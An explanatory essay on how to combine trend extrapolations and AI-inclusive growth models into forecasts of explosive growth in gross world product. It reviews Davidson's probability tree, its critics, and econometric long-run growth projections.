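# Combining trend extrapolation and growth models into one forecast of AI-driven growth

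## Two kinds of growth forecast and what a weight does

Long-run growth forecasts estimate how fast an economy's output will rise over decades. Climate projections and arguments about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the world economy depend on them. Most forecasters either extrapolate from past growth or model the causes of growth and work out what follows when one of them changes. If AI never becomes able to do most human work, the two methods give fairly similar forecasts, with growth near or below today's rate. If it does, the forecasts can differ widely, and a forecaster who takes both methods seriously has to decide how to combine them.

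Forecasts of AI-driven growth usually concern gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, estimates that GWP has grown about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. "Explosive growth" means GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, with a doubling every two to three years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add the condition that output must exceed its highest earlier level by 30%, so a quick rebound from a disaster does not count.

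Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. At a steady 2%, income doubles about every 35 years. Growth is super-exponential when the rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, and sub-exponential when the rate falls.

### Two trends that point different ways

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) starts from this trend. Economists often use the United States to represent the "frontier", the countries with the highest incomes and the most advanced technology. If this trend continues to 2100, GWP will grow a little faster than 2% a year, because population growth and catch-up by poorer countries add to it. Explosive growth would be far above this trend.

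Over a much longer period, growth appears to have accelerated. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses estimates of gross world product over the last 10,000 years. In these estimates, yearly growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Simple curves drawn through these points put explosive growth only decades away. But the early figures are very uncertain, and Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE.

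These two facts are compatible as descriptions of the past, because one is about income per person in rich countries and the other is about total world output. They conflict only when someone extrapolates them to 2100.

Both extensions are trend fits. A trend fit is a curve or statistical model fitted to past growth and carried forward, without representing causes such as workers, machines or ideas. AI can therefore change the forecast only after it has changed the output figures. Critics consider this a blind spot, but it also means the forecast does not depend on a theory of growth that could turn out to be false.

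### Why AI workers change the result in a growth model

A growth model is a set of equations for how labour, capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and ideas produce output and feed back on one another. Every such model contains at least one loop, in which output pays for new machines and the machines raise output.

At present that loop is weak because machines need people to use them. In Davidson's example, a billion good new laptops would raise world output if they went to the workers who would gain most, but after ten billion, the next billion would do almost nothing because nobody would be free to use them. Capital earns about a third of income, which on the usual assumptions means that doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. With a fixed saving rate, the number of new machines bought each year also rises by 26%, but the stock is twice as large,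 so its growth rate falls.

If AI systems can do any job a person can do, savings can buy workers as well as machines. Doubling both would double output, since one could build a second copy of every factory, staff it the same way and use the same designs. But some of the extra AI workers do research, so the designs also get better, and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns. It makes growth speed up, because more output buys more AI workers, who produce more ideas and more output.

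Erdil and Besiroglu express the argument with the equation *Y* = *A* × *K*^β, where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is the capital stock, including AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to *K* (if β = 1, doubling *K* doubles output). Research raises *A*, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology ends up higher when research effort is 1% larger. Growth accelerates whenever *r* + β is greater than 1. They take *r* to be about 0.32, an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68.

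In a simplified example with *r* = 0.32 and β = 1, doubling all the inputs multiplies output by about 2.5. A fixed rate of saving then buys 2.5 times as many new machines and AI workers for a stock only twice as large, so the stock's growth rate rises by a quarter. If the stock starts out growing at 3% a year, and we ignore wear and delays, the first doubling takes about 21 years and the tenth takes less than three. By the end of the tenth doubling, the stock is growing at about 28% a year.

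Growth above 30% a year does not require increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu work through a model with no technological progress in which growth passes that rate because AI workers are cheap to add. They roughly estimate that the hardware to match one human worker costs about $15,000, and at that cost a saving rate of about 20% is enough. The stock of such hardware can grow faster than a human population. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years.

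The loop can also start on a smaller scale than the world economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lets output stand for the revenue of a single AI firm, which pays for the computing power used to improve the firm's next systems.

Davidson's case for taking the mechanism seriously rests partly on history. He argues that before about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, so more output no longer led to more people. Growth settled at a roughly constant rate, sustained by a growing number of researchers working on ever harder problems. If that is right, a single theory explains both the long acceleration and the steady 2%, and AI workers would let more output lead to more ideas again. Many economists instead see the industrial revolution as a one-off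 change in how economies produce things, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

Not all growth models predict explosive growth, even with extensive automation. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone may not. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks in which the slowest limits the whole. In its preliminary results, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the past pattern of automation. The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI can replace people in nearly every task or only in most. Past data cannot settle that directly, because no economy has yet had machines of this kind.

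### What a weight does

Forecasters call a forecast based on comparable past cases an outside view, and one based on how the case at hand works an inside view. A trend fit is an outside view of growth. A growth model that includes AI workers is mostly an inside view, though its parameters still come from past data.

Either kind of forecast can produce a predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities a model assigns to all possible future values. A weight is one model's share of the combined forecast, and the weights sum to one. The usual way to apply them is the linear pool, which multiplies each model's probability by its weight and adds the results.

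Take an illustration with invented numbers. A trend fit to the modern 2% record gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability of 0.1%, since nothing in that record comes near 30%. A growth model gives it 60%, a figure that already includes some guess about when AI becomes able to replace workers. With equal weights the combined probability is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.05%,

or about 30%.

The weight does nearly all the work in this sum. With a weight of 10% on the growth model the answer is about 6%, and with 90% it is about 54%. The trend fit's own probability, by contrast, hardly matters. Make it a thousand times smaller and the combined figure moves from 30.05% to 30.00%. Somebody who thinks explosive growth absurd therefore gains almost nothing by sharpening the trend fit. They have to argue that the growth model deserves less weight, or that 60% is too high. (A rival rule, the logarithmic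 pool, takes a weighted geometric average instead, which for a yes-or-no event means averaging the odds geometrically. The same inputs then give a much lower figure, and the trend fit's probability matters a good deal.)

A weight can be read as the probability that a given model is the right description of the century. The 30% forecast then means an even chance that the growth model applies and, if it does, a 60% chance of explosive growth. This reading is incomplete because both models could be wrong, and the weights allow for that only if the forecaster adds a third possibility.

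### Averaging numbers and averaging distributions

The combined forecast depends on what the weights apply to. Suppose each model gives only a point forecast, its single best guess for yearly growth late in the century, and these are 2% for the trend fit and 30% for the growth model. With equal weights, the average is 16%. Neither model assigns much probability to growth near 16%, because the trend fit has the economy continuing as before and the growth model has a feedback loop that either takes hold or stalls.

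The average also depends on whether we average the growth rates or the resulting sizes of the economy. Averaging growth rates of 2% and 30% gives 16%. After ten years, an economy growing at 2% is about 1.2 times its original size, and one growing at 30% is about 13.8 times. The average of those two sizes is 7.5, which corresponds to growth of about 22% a year.

Averaging the distributions avoids both problems. The next table extends the illustration to the fastest yearly GWP growth the world reaches by 2100, again with invented numbers.

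| Fastest yearly GWP growth by 2100 | Trend fit | Growth model | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 99.5% | 30% | about 65% |
| 10% to 30% | 0.4% | 10% | about 5% |
| Above 30% | 0.1% | 60% | about 30% |

The combined forecast has two peaks, one at ordinary growth and one at explosive growth, with little probability between them. The 16% figure falls in the row with the least probability. Anyone planning for the century, such as a pension fund, would do better to prepare for both ordinary and explosive growth than for growth in between, which will probably never happen.

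Averaging point forecasts is useful when, for example, two forecasters put next year's growth at 2.0% and 2.4%. They are probably making slightly different errors about the same thing, and the errors partly cancel. Research on combining forecasts developed around such cases. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, the early work after a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger dealt with point forecasts, and researchers know less about combining whole distributions.

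### Ways of putting the two together

Davidson weighed the rival accounts by judgement and put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. Other economists forecast that the modern trend will continue and require strong evidence before they abandon it. An average with equal weights gives some protection against a structural break, a lasting change in how the economy behaves that makes past patterns misleading. Bayesian model averaging uses past data to set the weights, in proportion to each model's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened. Jones and Tonetti avoid the need to weight two models by building one that includes both the historical record and the feedback loop. Some forecasters predict growth separately for each AI scenario and then weight the scenarios by how likely they are. Others give a range of probabilities (an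 imprecise probability) or a set of scenarios instead of a single number. Trammell and Korinek, for example, set out the conditions for each growth path without assigning probabilities.

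## Weighing rival accounts of growth by judgement

Davidson's 2021 report is the fullest example of a forecaster weighing trend fits against growth models by judgement to reach a numerical forecast. The forecast mattered to Open Philanthropy, which published the report, because Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80% chance that AI would push GWP growth to 20% or 30% a year by 2100. If economists had good grounds to expect growth near 3% for the rest of the century, her estimate had to be far too high.

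### Three stories about growth

Davidson sorts existing forecasts into three "stories". The standard story extends the steady 2% trend in income per person, though he also includes forecasts of a slowdown and of a rise to 4%. Some economists who hold it statistically extrapolate the record since about 1900, and others build growth models in which technology keeps improving at its recent rate. Both methods put the chance of explosive growth at practically zero, but he gives this result little weight because their equations assume a constant long-run rate.

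He takes expert opinion more seriously. In the survey he uses, the combined forecast was that income per person would grow 2.06% a year to 2100, and every expert put at least 90% probability on average growth below 6%. He calls this the standard story's most compelling evidence against explosive growth. But he discounts it somewhat because the experts saw growth figures only for 1900 to 2000, rated their own expertise at about six out of ten, and were not asked about extreme outcomes.

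In the explosive growth story, the long acceleration of world output continues. David Roodman fitted a model to the long record, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson does not accept this by default, because such models rely on the link from output to population that broke around 1880, and they imply that growth should already be about 7% a year.

The ignorance story suits people who trust neither the standard story nor the explosive one. On this view, growth has risen a great deal and nobody is sure why, so another rise can't be ruled out. The ignorance story gives some weight to both of the other stories and some to a future that neither describes. Davidson thinks it also suits economists who see the industrial revolution as a one-off change. To rule out explosive growth by extending the trend since then, they need a reason to think no more such changes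 will come. Being unable to imagine one is a weak reason, since people in 1600 could not have imagined the factories that came later.

On the raw data alone, he would give the standard story more weight for the near future, because its data are more recent and more reliable. For longer horizons he would shift weight towards the explosive story, which draws on a much longer series. He sets no schedule for the shift, but the logic is sound enough, since a century without a break in the trend is good evidence about the next ten years and weaker evidence about the next eighty.

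### From the stories to a tree

When Davidson comes to his own figures, in the report's Appendix G, he stops weighting the stories directly. He asks a series of questions, each of which assumes particular answers to the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The outcomes refer to yearly growth in GWP per person, where the headline definition uses total GWP:

- Explosive growth: above 30% for more than ten years, starting before 2100.
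- Significant increase: above 5% for more than twenty years, with no explosion.
- Exponential growth: an average within the recent range, between 1.5% and 5%.
- Sub-exponential growth: an average below 1.5%.

He begins with the level of AI that would be enough, on which growth models disagree. Some require machines' share of income to pass a threshold, while others require machines to be able to replace any worker, even if that takes a very large number of machines. The models he trusts most require automation to spread quickly through a very wide range of tasks, in research as well as production. His concrete stand-in for the requirement is a "virtual worker", an AI system that can do anything a top-quality human worker could do remotely, and he expects such systems to lead quickly to capable robots. He calls this stand-in "extremely rough-and-ready" and says the true requirement could be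 higher or lower.

The virtual worker also has to arrive early enough. In the growth models, reaching 30% growth could take a few decades even after machines can do every job, because someone has to build enough of them. He therefore sets a deadline of 2080, which he considers conservative because he expects the delay to last years, not decades.

To estimate the chance of meeting that deadline he averages three forecasts. A survey of AI researchers suggests 45%. Cotra's estimate, which asks when the necessary computing power will become affordable, gives 70% as its best guess, and he marks this down to 50%. His own earlier estimate, from the history of comparable technologies, gives 15%. He puts 0.7 of the weight on Cotra's framework and 0.15 on each of the others:

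0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%,

which he rounds to 45%. This is a linear pool inside the tree, with weights chosen by judgement.

Davidson estimates the probability that growth would explode if the virtual worker arrived. He starts by giving 80% to "idea-based" theories, in which income grows in the long run because research improves technology. These include his own account of history, and with realistic parameters they imply that AI workers would cause explosive growth. He raises the 80% to 90% because several other kinds of model imply the same, then lowers it to 80% again because all the models might fail in an economy where machines can replace every worker. He also gives a 25% chance that an unanticipated bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, a question he says he has researched very little. The result is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. He says he would have chosen something nearer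 75% if he had picked the figure directly.

If a bottleneck intervenes, he gives an 80% chance that growth passes 5% first, since large countries have already grown faster than that. If AI workers have no strong tendency to speed up growth, he gives a slowdown a 65% chance.

On the other main branch, no virtual worker arrives by 2080. He gives 2% to explosive growth happening anyway, for instance through computer emulation of human brains or a cause nobody has thought of, and he would accept 5% to 10% as reasonable. Otherwise he gives 65% to a slowdown. He starts from his 75% confidence that steady growth in income has depended on a growing population, since the United Nations expects population growth to slow markedly this century. He then subtracts ten points because weaker forms of AI might sustain growth.

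Multiplying out his figures gives the following table.

| Growth per person | Virtual worker by 2080 | No virtual worker by 2080 | Total | Figure Davidson reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 27.0% | 1.1% | 28% | about 30% |
| Significant increase | 7.2% | 0% | 7% | about 8% |
| Exponential | 5.0% | 18.9% | 24% | about 25% |
| Sub-exponential | 5.9% | 35.0% | 41% | about 40% |

His reported figures add up to 103% because he rounds them to avoid any look of precision. (One of his notes gives even odds in place of 65% for the slowdown where AI workers have no strong effect, but this would move only about one point between the last two rows.)

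The tree still contains all three stories. The branch without a virtual worker is mostly the standard story in its slow-growth version, and the other branch is mostly the explosive story, with AI systems in place of a growing population. The ignorance story accounts for the 2% and for the doubt that brings 90% back down to 80%. The weight on each story now depends largely on a question of fact, whether AI can replace human workers by 2080. This gives a second reason to favour the explosive story at longer horizons, because AI will have had more time to arrive.

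Every step relies on judgement, but some judgements have much more evidence behind them than others. Davidson's 80% for idea-based theories is based on a long review of growth models, while he describes the 80% for growth passing 5% as somewhat arbitrary. How he divides up the problem is also a judgement, and it affects the result, as the gap between 60% and 75% shows. Breaking an event into several steps that must all succeed often lowers the estimate, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Neither the 60% nor the 75% is obviously better.

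### Why the main text says only "above 10%"

Davidson gets the figure in his conclusion by multiplying two lower bounds, a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a one-third chance that explosive growth then follows. His central estimates of 45% and 60% give 27%, and adding the chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28%.

He prefers the lower bound because he does not think the central figure is stable. On a different day, he writes, his probability might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He does consider it robust that explosive, exponential and sub-exponential growth each deserve more than 10%. That was also enough for Open Philanthropy's purpose, since nobody can dismiss a forecast just because it requires an event with a probability above 10%. Quoting 10% as his best estimate therefore understates it by a factor of about three.

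### A reviewer who found 30% growth very unlikely

Open Philanthropy asked several experts to review the report. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, praises its balance but calls growth of 30% "very unlikely" and declines to give a number. (He is not Charles Jones, who wrote *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, though the two have written together on AI and growth.) He accepts that growth sped up enormously in the nineteenth century but disputes what follows from it.

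Davidson argued that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Jones replied that the ratio depends on an uncertain starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite, which nobody would take as evidence that infinite growth is possible. He said the record firmly supports a gain of about three percentage points. Davidson answered with two imaginary economists in 1600, when growth had gone from 0.03% to 0.3%. The one who counted in percentage points would have wrongly called 3% unthinkable. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that societies had sustained through several doublings of output, which rules out infinite ratios. Still, he agreed with the direction of the criticism and said it made him less inclined to rely on the argument. The dispute also affects trend fits.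 Davidson notes that his own extrapolation reaches explosive growth much later if each change in the growth rate adds to the old rate instead of multiplying it.

Jones also notes that if income per person grew by 30% a year, it would double about every two and a half years and be roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years (nearer 700 with exact compounding). Average income in the United States is now about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation, so the gain would be some ten times everything achieved in history. Davidson pointed out that for most of history better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, and he preferred to compare ten years at 30% with the past century of growth. Jones accepted that he might have overstated the point and replied that much depends on how long the 30% growth lasts.

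The two also disagreed about how quickly an economy can rebuild itself. Jones expects airlines, pilots and other owners of old equipment and skills to resist whatever replaces them. Davidson suggested a route to fast growth that needs little new infrastructure. Average world income is about $10,000, and some people already consume $1 million a year. Bringing everyone up to that level would multiply output by 100, which takes about 18 years at 30% growth. Jones considers this a separate issue, because poor countries mostly fail to adopt technology that already exists, often because of bad government, and he sees no account of how AI would fix that. Jones's argument is stronger here. Davidson replied that skilled migrants earn high salaries even in poor countries, which shows that skill matters but doesn't address bad government.

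Jones argues mainly from bottlenecks, the tasks that improve slowly and so come to dominate the economy. In 2018, one farmer with a combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but such productivity has had a modest effect on GDP because corn became cheap and farming shrank to a couple of percent of the US economy. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using what he takes to be a standard parameter value, gets a fourfold rise.

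The gap comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Davidson assumes two thirds, while a gain of only 50% in his formula requires about 0.37. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. This favours Davidson because it includes his value and excludes 0.37, although substitution may be harder between tasks than between capital and labour. But even a fourfold rise would sustain growth of 30% a year for only a little over five years, about half as long as his definition of explosive growth requires. Davidson says that to sustain it for the full period, the AI systems would also have to improve other things people want, such as construction or medicine that extends life.

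Most of Jones's objections concern one step of the tree, the 25% chance of a bottleneck. Raising that chance to 90% would lower the total probability of explosive growth to about 5%. The disagreement also turned out to be smaller than it had first seemed, because Jones allowed that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, and Appendix G requires only a little over a decade.

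### Grading the objections one at a time

Erdil and Besiroglu start from growth models that predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers. They then consider nine reasons why this might not happen and rate how likely each is to be decisive, using a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means 10% to 33% and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

| Chance of blocking explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
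| Unlikely (10% to 33%) | Regulation; scarce inputs such as land and energy; slow automation; difficulty in making AI systems do what people intend; GDP statistics that miss the change |
| Very unlikely (1% to 10%) | Research harder than expected; a preference for goods made by humans; the record of earlier technologies; physical limits |

Their grade for scarce inputs combines an outside view with an inside view. For the outside view, they note that growth has accelerated about thirtyfold (1.5 orders of magnitude) since the agricultural era. In their account, one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population growth became the limit. A statistical rule that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has occurred then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold again. For the inside view, they look at particular inputs. People have built on only about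 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the energy reaching the planet is about a thousand times what people use. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold even with no gain in efficiency. China's economy has grown by about 15% in its best years, half the rate in question, without help from advanced AI. On this evidence they lower the 40% to "unlikely", without saying by how much.

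If the nine objections were independent, and each had a probability in the middle of its band, the grades would combine into a chance of about 24% that none of them blocked explosive growth. The ends of the bands give anything from 9% to 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", meaning 33% to 66%, if AI can do nearly all tasks, and they call any figure under 20% unreasonably low. They justify the higher figure by arguing that the objections are correlated. If very capable AI is good at getting round obstacles, it will probably get round several of them, and if it is not, several will hold at once. The chance that at least one objection holds is then lower than if they were independent. The argument is valid, but they don't estimate the size of the correlation, which could account for a large part of the final probability.

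Erdil and Besiroglu's introduction gives a broader estimate, that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century are "about even". Even at the top of their band, 66%, this requires at least a 76% chance that the automation happens. Davidson gives a 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080. His 60% chance of explosive growth once such AI exists falls inside their band, so the difference between his overall 30% and their even odds comes largely from expectations about AI. (Erdil and Besiroglu describe his 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but in Appendix G it is the overall probability, and the conditional figure is 60%.) The agreement on the economics is also weaker evidence than two independent estimates would give, because Erdil and Besiroglu rely on many of the same growth models, thank Davidson for comments, and also had support from Open Philanthropy.

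### What can be said for judgement, and against it

The case for judgement is that it can use all the evidence, and no other method can. Davidson draws on ten thousand years of output estimates, a survey of AI researchers, guesses at the computing power of the brain, population forecasts and China's experience of rapid growth. A statistical procedure that sets weights from past data can use only evidence to which every model assigns a probability, and a growth model assigns none to pilots lobbying against a new kind of aircraft. Leaving such evidence out is also a decision about its worth, because it gives the evidence zero weight.

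The objection is that nobody can check the weights. A weather forecaster who says 30% on many days can count how often it rained on those days. Explosive growth by 2100 is a single event, so the outcome will be little evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. Davidson also warns that experts, including the economists in the survey, tend to give ranges that are too narrow and to stay close to their first guess. The warning applies to him as well, and he seems aware of this, given his remark about 15% on one day and 60% on another.

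A defender of judgement can reply that other methods have the same problem. Equal weights are also a choice, as is giving the growth model zero weight, and there is no past growth explosion to test either choice against. People can at least check the parts of a tree separately. For example, William Nordhaus proposed seven tests on US data that should give early warning of explosive growth led by computing. Five pointed away from it and two suggested a date around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 and changed it little for later decades.

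I find the reply persuasive for the parts but much less so for the total. The early-warning tests provide evidence about when growth might accelerate, and by 2080 we will know whether a virtual worker has arrived. But no evidence of that kind will show whether 80% was the right weight for idea-based theories, and the total depends on that figure as much as on the others.

Both sets of figures are now some years old. The page for Davidson's report on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still gives the 2021 numbers, with an editor's note that some content may be outdated. Erdil and Besiroglu kept their even odds in the 2024 revision of their paper. The 45% is probably the most outdated number in Davidson's tree, because all three forecasts behind it predate the current generation of AI systems. A reader can replace it and keep the rest of the tree.

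## Keeping the modern growth trend as the forecast

Many economists would extend the growth of the past century and put a margin of error around it, rather than draw a tree like Davidson's. This amounts to giving the trend fit a weight close to 100%.

### The case for the trend

Electricity, the car and the computer each changed how people live and work, but none brought a lasting rise in growth at the frontier. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) put income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at about $4,600 in 1900 and $41,500 in 2017 in constant prices, an average growth rate of 1.9% a year. Their estimate of the underlying growth rate varies, but 1.9% lies within its 67% uncertainty range at every date.

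The computer is the most striking example because it improved so quickly. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Yet US growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) peaked in the 1950s and then slowed, to 1.0% a year in 2000–14. Electricity and the car coincided with decades of rising productivity growth before that peak, so a trend forecaster can argue only that such technologies haven't raised growth permanently.

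Nordhaus explains that such fast progress had so little effect because goods that become cheap usually shrink as a share of spending, much as Benjamin Jones argued about corn. Across 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share slightly, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The modern data are also by far the best available. Müller and colleagues use data from 113 countries that produce 96% of world output. Their data cover only 36 to 52 countries before 1950, but the curves that point to an early explosion depend on estimates of ancient output, which are far worse.

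The weak point is the assumption that AI belongs in the same class as electricity. Nordhaus thinks it does not, although he doubts that an acceleration is near. Steam and electricity multiplied human work, while sufficiently advanced AI would replace the intelligence behind it. In his example of an aircraft cockpit, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and going from one to none makes it infinite. Growth over a century of technologies that needed people to run them is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of AI that can run without them.

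### Forecasting from slow movements

Extending the 1.9% trend in a straight line gives no margin of error, and over a century that margin matters more than the line itself. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops a way to estimate it. Booms and recessions are little help in predicting income in 2100, so the method filters them out. It fits the logarithm of each country's income with a constant, a straight line and a set of slow waves, and keeps only their coefficients. For a country with 118 years of data, this reduces 118 numbers to 17 and removes movements shorter than about 15 years.

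Müller, Stock and Watson then describe growth at the frontier with a simple process:

growth in year *t* = μ + *u*ₜ + short-run noise

*u*ₜ = ρ × *u*ₜ₋₁ + a new shock

Here μ is the long-run average and *u*ₜ is a slowly varying error. Because ρ is just below one, a deviation fades over generations. With ρ = 0.993, if growth is one percentage point above average today, the best guess for a century from now is half a point above. Individual countries drift slowly around the frontier path, some together with others in their region.

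The resulting forecast has frontier income per person growing at a median of 1.9% a year to 2118, with a 67% range of 0.9% to 2.7%. Over a century, income would multiply by about 2.5 at the low end of that range and about 14 at the high end.

Much of that width comes from one parameter, which sets how far the underlying growth rate tends to wander from its average. The 118 years of growth data contain almost no information about this parameter, so its estimate stays close to the prior distribution that Müller and colleagues chose. They centred the prior on a standard deviation of about one percentage point because that roughly covers the 25-year growth rates in the record. A prior that favoured more wandering gave a wider range and a lower median. They accept that others might choose differently, and they see it as a strength that the model reduces a huge question to one about a single number.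 This does make it easier to see where people disagree, but it also means that a forecast that looks purely statistical relies on judgement for the quantity that matters most here, much as Davidson's does.

They also tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic, with about half the countries finishing in the lowest quarter of the range predicted for their position relative to the frontier. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did well. The forecasts for the frontier itself showed no problem, but there were only six and they overlapped, so they were unlikely to reveal one.

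### Twenty-five standard deviations

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts with an econometric projection. Its main result is a median forecast of 2.1% average annual growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Davidson treats the survey as the best evidence for the standard story, but the paper found much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed.

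Growth of 30% is about 25 standard deviations above that median. On a bell curve, the probability of growth that high is less than one in 10¹³⁰. There are several reasons not to take this probability literally and rule out 30% growth.

The standard deviation describes average growth over 90 years, and explosive growth need not last that long. Suppose income per person grows at 2% for 80 years and then at 30% for ten. The 90-year average is about 4.8%, only around two and a half standard deviations above the mean, and a bell curve gives an average at least that high a probability of a little under 1%. Every expert in the survey was at least 90% confident that average growth would not exceed 6%, but the explosion would have to last about 14 years to push the average past that level. The experts probably weren't thinking of a late explosion when they answered, but their stated ranges still leave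 room for one that lasts a decade.

The probability also depends on the shape of the distribution. Statisticians often use the Student's *t* distribution for data with occasional extreme values. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it gives an outcome 25 standard deviations from the mean a probability of about one in 75,000, more than 120 orders of magnitude higher than a normal distribution does. Müller and colleagues estimate that their data amount to about 16 independent observations of slow growth, far too few to tell the two shapes apart.

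The model's prior also caps the wandering parameter at two percentage points. Even at that maximum, the underlying growth rate would have to drift 14 standard deviations to reach 30%.

For comparison, Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance of an event that has not yet happened. Given only 118 years without a break, it implies a 39% chance of at least one in the next 75 years. That figure is too high for this purpose, because the rule assumes a 50% chance of a break in the first year and because a break could just as well be a collapse. But 118 years without a break cannot lower a sensible prior to one in 10¹³⁰.

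Even a probability of one in 75,000 adds almost nothing to a linear pool, so the case for keeping the trend as the forecast still depends on the trend's weight in the pool, and therefore on the chance of a break being low.

### A statistical model corrected by experts

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, needed growth projections to 2300 to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how the institute combined a trend model with expert opinion. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses the same projections, so the combination has been used in practice.

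Rennert and colleagues started with 2,000 simulated futures from the model of Müller and colleagues, each giving a path of income per person for every country. In 2019 and 2020 they interviewed ten economists for about two hours each. The economists first answered 11 questions with known answers, which let the interviewers score how well each economist judged their own uncertainty. Each then gave a median and four outer percentiles (1st, 5th, 95th and 99th) for OECD income per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Rennert and colleagues averaged the economists' distributions in two ways, with equal weights and with weights based on the scores. Both ways gave a lower median and a narrower range than the model.

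The next step was a linear pool in which the survey's weight rises in a straight line from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200, then stays there. The weight is about 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100. An algorithm then adjusted the probabilities of the 2,000 paths until the whole set matched the pooled distribution in each target year. This made paths with growth the experts thought unlikely less probable, but didn't change the figures in them.

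Davidson also shifts weight as the forecast horizon lengthens, but towards a story in which growth might explode, whereas the institute's schedule shifts it towards a narrower and lower forecast. Both have a reason not to rely on recent data for the distant future, but they disagree about what should replace it.

The experts put the 1st and 99th percentiles of long-run growth at −0.6% and 4.4% a year. Rennert and colleagues used these limits and the historical record to drop the model's most extreme paths. No country in their long-run data had grown by more than 3% a year for a century, and they argued that averages above 5% to 2300 came from the model's assumptions, not the data. They consulted James Stock, one of the model's makers, before dropping the paths. Their argument is sound, but it applies equally to the low probability that the same model gives to everything beyond its usual range.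 If that probability also comes from the model's assumptions, it is poor evidence that such growth is unlikely.

The adjustment can only change the probabilities of paths the model has already produced. None of those paths has explosive growth, so the procedure could not have given it any probability even if an expert had believed in it. This may do little harm for climate policy, since much of the social cost of carbon comes from futures with low growth, but it means the projections are not evidence that explosive growth is improbable.

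### Looking for early signs

Nordhaus instead asked what the economy should look like if an acceleration were on its way. He calls the acceleration a "singularity" and dates it from the year growth passes 20%. His model has two inputs, labour and rapidly improving "information capital" such as computers and software. If firms can easily replace labour with information capital, they use more and more of it, its share of income rises towards 100%, and growth speeds up without limit.

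In one simulation, labour is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. The threshold is an elasticity of one, below which the acceleration fades out.

The 2017 version of the paper has six tests of this account, all on US data.

| Sign of a coming acceleration | What Nordhaus found | Result |
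|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Slower since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though computers' share has slipped | Positive, but over a century away |
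| Hidden gains from computing appearing in other industries | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

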